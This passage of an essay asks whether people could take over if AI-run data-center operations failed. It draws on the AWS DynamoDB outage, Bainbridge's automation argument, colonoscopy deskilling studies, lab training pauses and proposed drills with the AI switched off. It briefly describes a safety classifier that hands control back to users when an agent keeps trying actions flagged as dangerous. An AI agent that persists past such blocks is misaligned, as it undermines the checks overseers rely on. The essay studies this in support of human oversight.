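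One Enactor was running unusually late that night. Suppose it was applying list 100 while another Enactor applied list 110. The late one had checked only at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, so it overwrote list 110 with list 100. The other Enactor then deleted list 100 as out of date. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region pointing to nothing, and no Enactor could apply another list. Engineers had to correct the problem by hand.

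The engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause of the outage. After another 37 minutes, they had a temporary fix that repaired some of their internal tools, which had also failed. They restored all the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

But the outage continued for another 12 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue. AWS says it had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. By 5:28 a.m. the system had reconnected to every server.

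Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from the network load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors ended. The override was complete, since the service ran without the automation until engineers switched it back on at 2:09 p.m. It worked partly because automatic failover matters only when equipment really breaks, so the service could do without it for a few hours.

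AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which have to change when AWS adds capacity or a machine fails. AWS doesn't explain how it updated them in the meantime, or how much extra work that took.

Neither company attributed its outage to AI. The outages are still relevant because staff need working tools, access to the affected systems and a recovery procedure whatever kind of software has failed. Some AI faults would be harder to deal with. Both outages were obvious within minutes, and AWS could trace its fault to one outdated check and plan a fix. A learned controller that wastes a little energy, or an agent that sometimes picks the wrong repair, might run for months before anyone notices, and engineers might not be able to reproduce the mistake.

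### Bainbridge's argument

The AWS engineers succeeded because they knew their systems well enough to improvise. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation gradually takes that knowledge away. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep whatever is left over, along with the job of watching the automation.
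2. What is left over includes the unusual faults, so people take over when something is already wrong. At that moment they need to be more skilled than usual, and less busy.
3. Skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while one out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant or his own action is at fault.
4. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and it develops only through practice and feedback. Classroom teaching can't replace it.
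5. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors would rely on skills from years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. A company could therefore automate, see no problem for ten years, and then lose its fallback as the older staff retired.

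The same pattern could develop in incident response. If an engineer who resolved 50 incidents a year now resolves five because agents handle the rest, those five are mostly ones the agents couldn't solve. Something similar happens on a small scale in Claude Code. If Anthropic's classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then gets the sessions in which the agent keeps trying actions the classifier flags as dangerous.

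Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also wrote that if a fault develops within seconds, too fast for people to handle, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

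### Google's reply

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't scale. They want engineers to write the limits that agents must obey, prepare the verified examples that test them, and review designs and policies instead of individual changes. They see human approval at L2 partly as a short stage while people learn to trust the safeguards.

Anthropic's figures give this view some support. Testers rarely stopped a dangerous command, while a well-built automatic check usually did, and users pushed back more on plans than on individual steps. Bainbridge herself saw that people can't check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results are acceptable. The dispute is over what a person needs to know to judge the results or set good limits. An engineer who has never moved traffic off a failing group of machines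 may not think to require spare capacity elsewhere.

Google's method also depends on manual work in a way that Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't discuss. The examples that guide the agents, and many of the reference answers that test them, come from engineers' repairs. If agents handle more of the routine incidents, engineers will produce fewer examples of routine repairs. Google could check the agents' successful repairs and use them as examples instead, but the agents would then be learning from themselves unless experts reviewed a good share of those repairs.

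If Bainbridge is right, engineers should take longer to restore a service by hand the longer it has been since they last did so, and people hired after the agents arrived should do worse than those hired before. If Google is right, these differences should be small or unimportant, because good limits prevent most incidents from reaching a person and simple automated fallbacks handle many of the rest. AWS's server management failure supports Bainbridge's view, since no procedure covered it and people had to work out a response. But AWS then built a test suite for the recovery process, which is the kind of work Google wants engineers to do.

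### Measured skill loss

No published study seems to have measured skill loss among data center or reliability staff who work with AI. The nearest evidence concerns doctors who use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen as they look for polyps during colonoscopies. A 2025 study in four Polish centers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

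The Polish study was not a controlled trial, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure "might reduce" detection without AI, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence, but it missed a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after they used the software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

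| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Six of the 13 did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed about the same. But the trial could have missed a real loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

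Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when each team measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working unaided, which is encouraging for a planned return to manual work. But an outage is closer to the Polish conditions, because an engineer who normally relies on AI suddenly has to manage without it and doesn't get 100 practice cases in which to recover.

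Doctors who use polyp-detection software still steer the instrument and remove the polyps themselves. By Bainbridge's argument, an operator whose controller sets every pump would be expected to lose more skill, because the operator does none of the work.

### Stopping is not taking over

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The companies made these decisions themselves. The pauses are good evidence that people at both companies could still stop powerful AI systems, even at a commercial cost.

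Paused training runs are weak evidence that people could take over from AI. When a company pauses a run, nobody has to do the training by hand. The saved model stays on disk, and the pause mainly causes delay. But the chips still need cooling, and users of the company's released models still expect replies. If AI had been controlling the pumps or repairing those services, the company would have needed someone or something else to do that work immediately. Google's red button for its agents has the same limit, because stopping an agent doesn't provide a replacement to do its work.

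OpenAI's pause on tool use comes closest to a test, because an agent can't investigate a fault or resize a cluster without tools. If operations staff lost agents they normally used, comparing their repair times before and during the pause would help show how dependent they had become.

### Drills with the AI switched off

A proper test would switch the AI off on purpose, under realistic conditions, and measure what happened. Facebook already ran "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline. The company credits them with helping it restore its services safely in 2021, when power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. But it had never simulated the loss of the backbone, so the drills had not prepared staff to lose their tools and their access at the same moment. A drill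 without AI could cover all four conditions:

| Condition | What the drill does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Introduces a slow fault that staff on shift don't know about | Time until someone reports it |
| Access | Cuts off the usual network route and internal tools | Time to reach working controls |
| Time | Starts at a busy hour with normal staffing, and includes some bad repair proposals | Share of the bad proposals that staff refuse |
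| Fallback | Keeps the AI off long enough for work to build up | Share of normal service kept, and the size of the backlog |

The length of a drill matters because a team can hide a staff shortage for a few hours by postponing work. In the earlier example, a team sized for 100 incidents a week faces 400 once the agents are off. In a four-hour drill, about ten incidents arrive and the team falls behind by about seven, which it can catch up on later. After a full day it is behind by about 43, and after a week by 300.

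A few drills also provide only limited evidence. A company that ran one drill a month for a year and passed all 12 could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, by the same calculation that applies to an agent's repairs. Short, frequent exercises would add evidence with little extra work. For example, a team could handle one routine alert per shift without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators.

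The main objection to drills is that they can cause outages. A company can reduce that risk by first requiring approval for every action, then switching the agents off for one small service, and only later for larger ones. It can also leave the AI running in shadow mode, so that the AI can take back control quickly and engineers can compare its proposals with what staff did. Over a few years, the records would also show whether people without recent practice do worse, a point on which Bainbridge and Google disagree.

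Companies would have to publish the results of failed drills as well as successful ones. AWS already commits to publishing a summary of any major outage, covering its scope, contributing factors and planned fixes, and to keeping it online for at least five years. The same format would suit drills. In its October 2025 summary, AWS admitted that engineers had no recovery procedure for the system that manages its servers. A drill could have exposed that gap before customers lost service.
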